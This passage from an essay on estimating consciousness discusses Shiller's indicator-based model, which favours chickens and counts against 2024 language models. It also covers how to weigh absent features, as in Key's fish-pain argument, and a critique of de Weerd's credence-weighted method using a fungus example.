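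Shiller and colleagues have applied a more elaborate version that uses expert ratings. It links 13 perspectives on consciousness to 206 indicators through 20 features, only one of which is self-modelling. Their results strongly favour consciousness in chickens and count against it in 2024 language models.

Anyone who uses de Weerd's method also has to decide what a missing feature means. When Key argued that fish lack the brain structures that produce pain in humans, many researchers replied that other structures might produce it in fish. On this view, the absence should not lower anyone's estimate. De Weerd thinks a theorist has a stronger case if they can explain what consciousness does and what any creature would need in order to do it. The zeros for the fungus depend on such an argument.

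The four credences in the example add up to 1, which implies that one of the four theories must be right. But De Weerd accepts that there is reason to have very low confidence in every current theory. Someone who gave all four together a credence of only 0.3 would have to guess a probability for the remaining 0.7, with no theory to support the guess. For the fungus, even a guess of 0.1 would contribute more to the result than all four theories combined.
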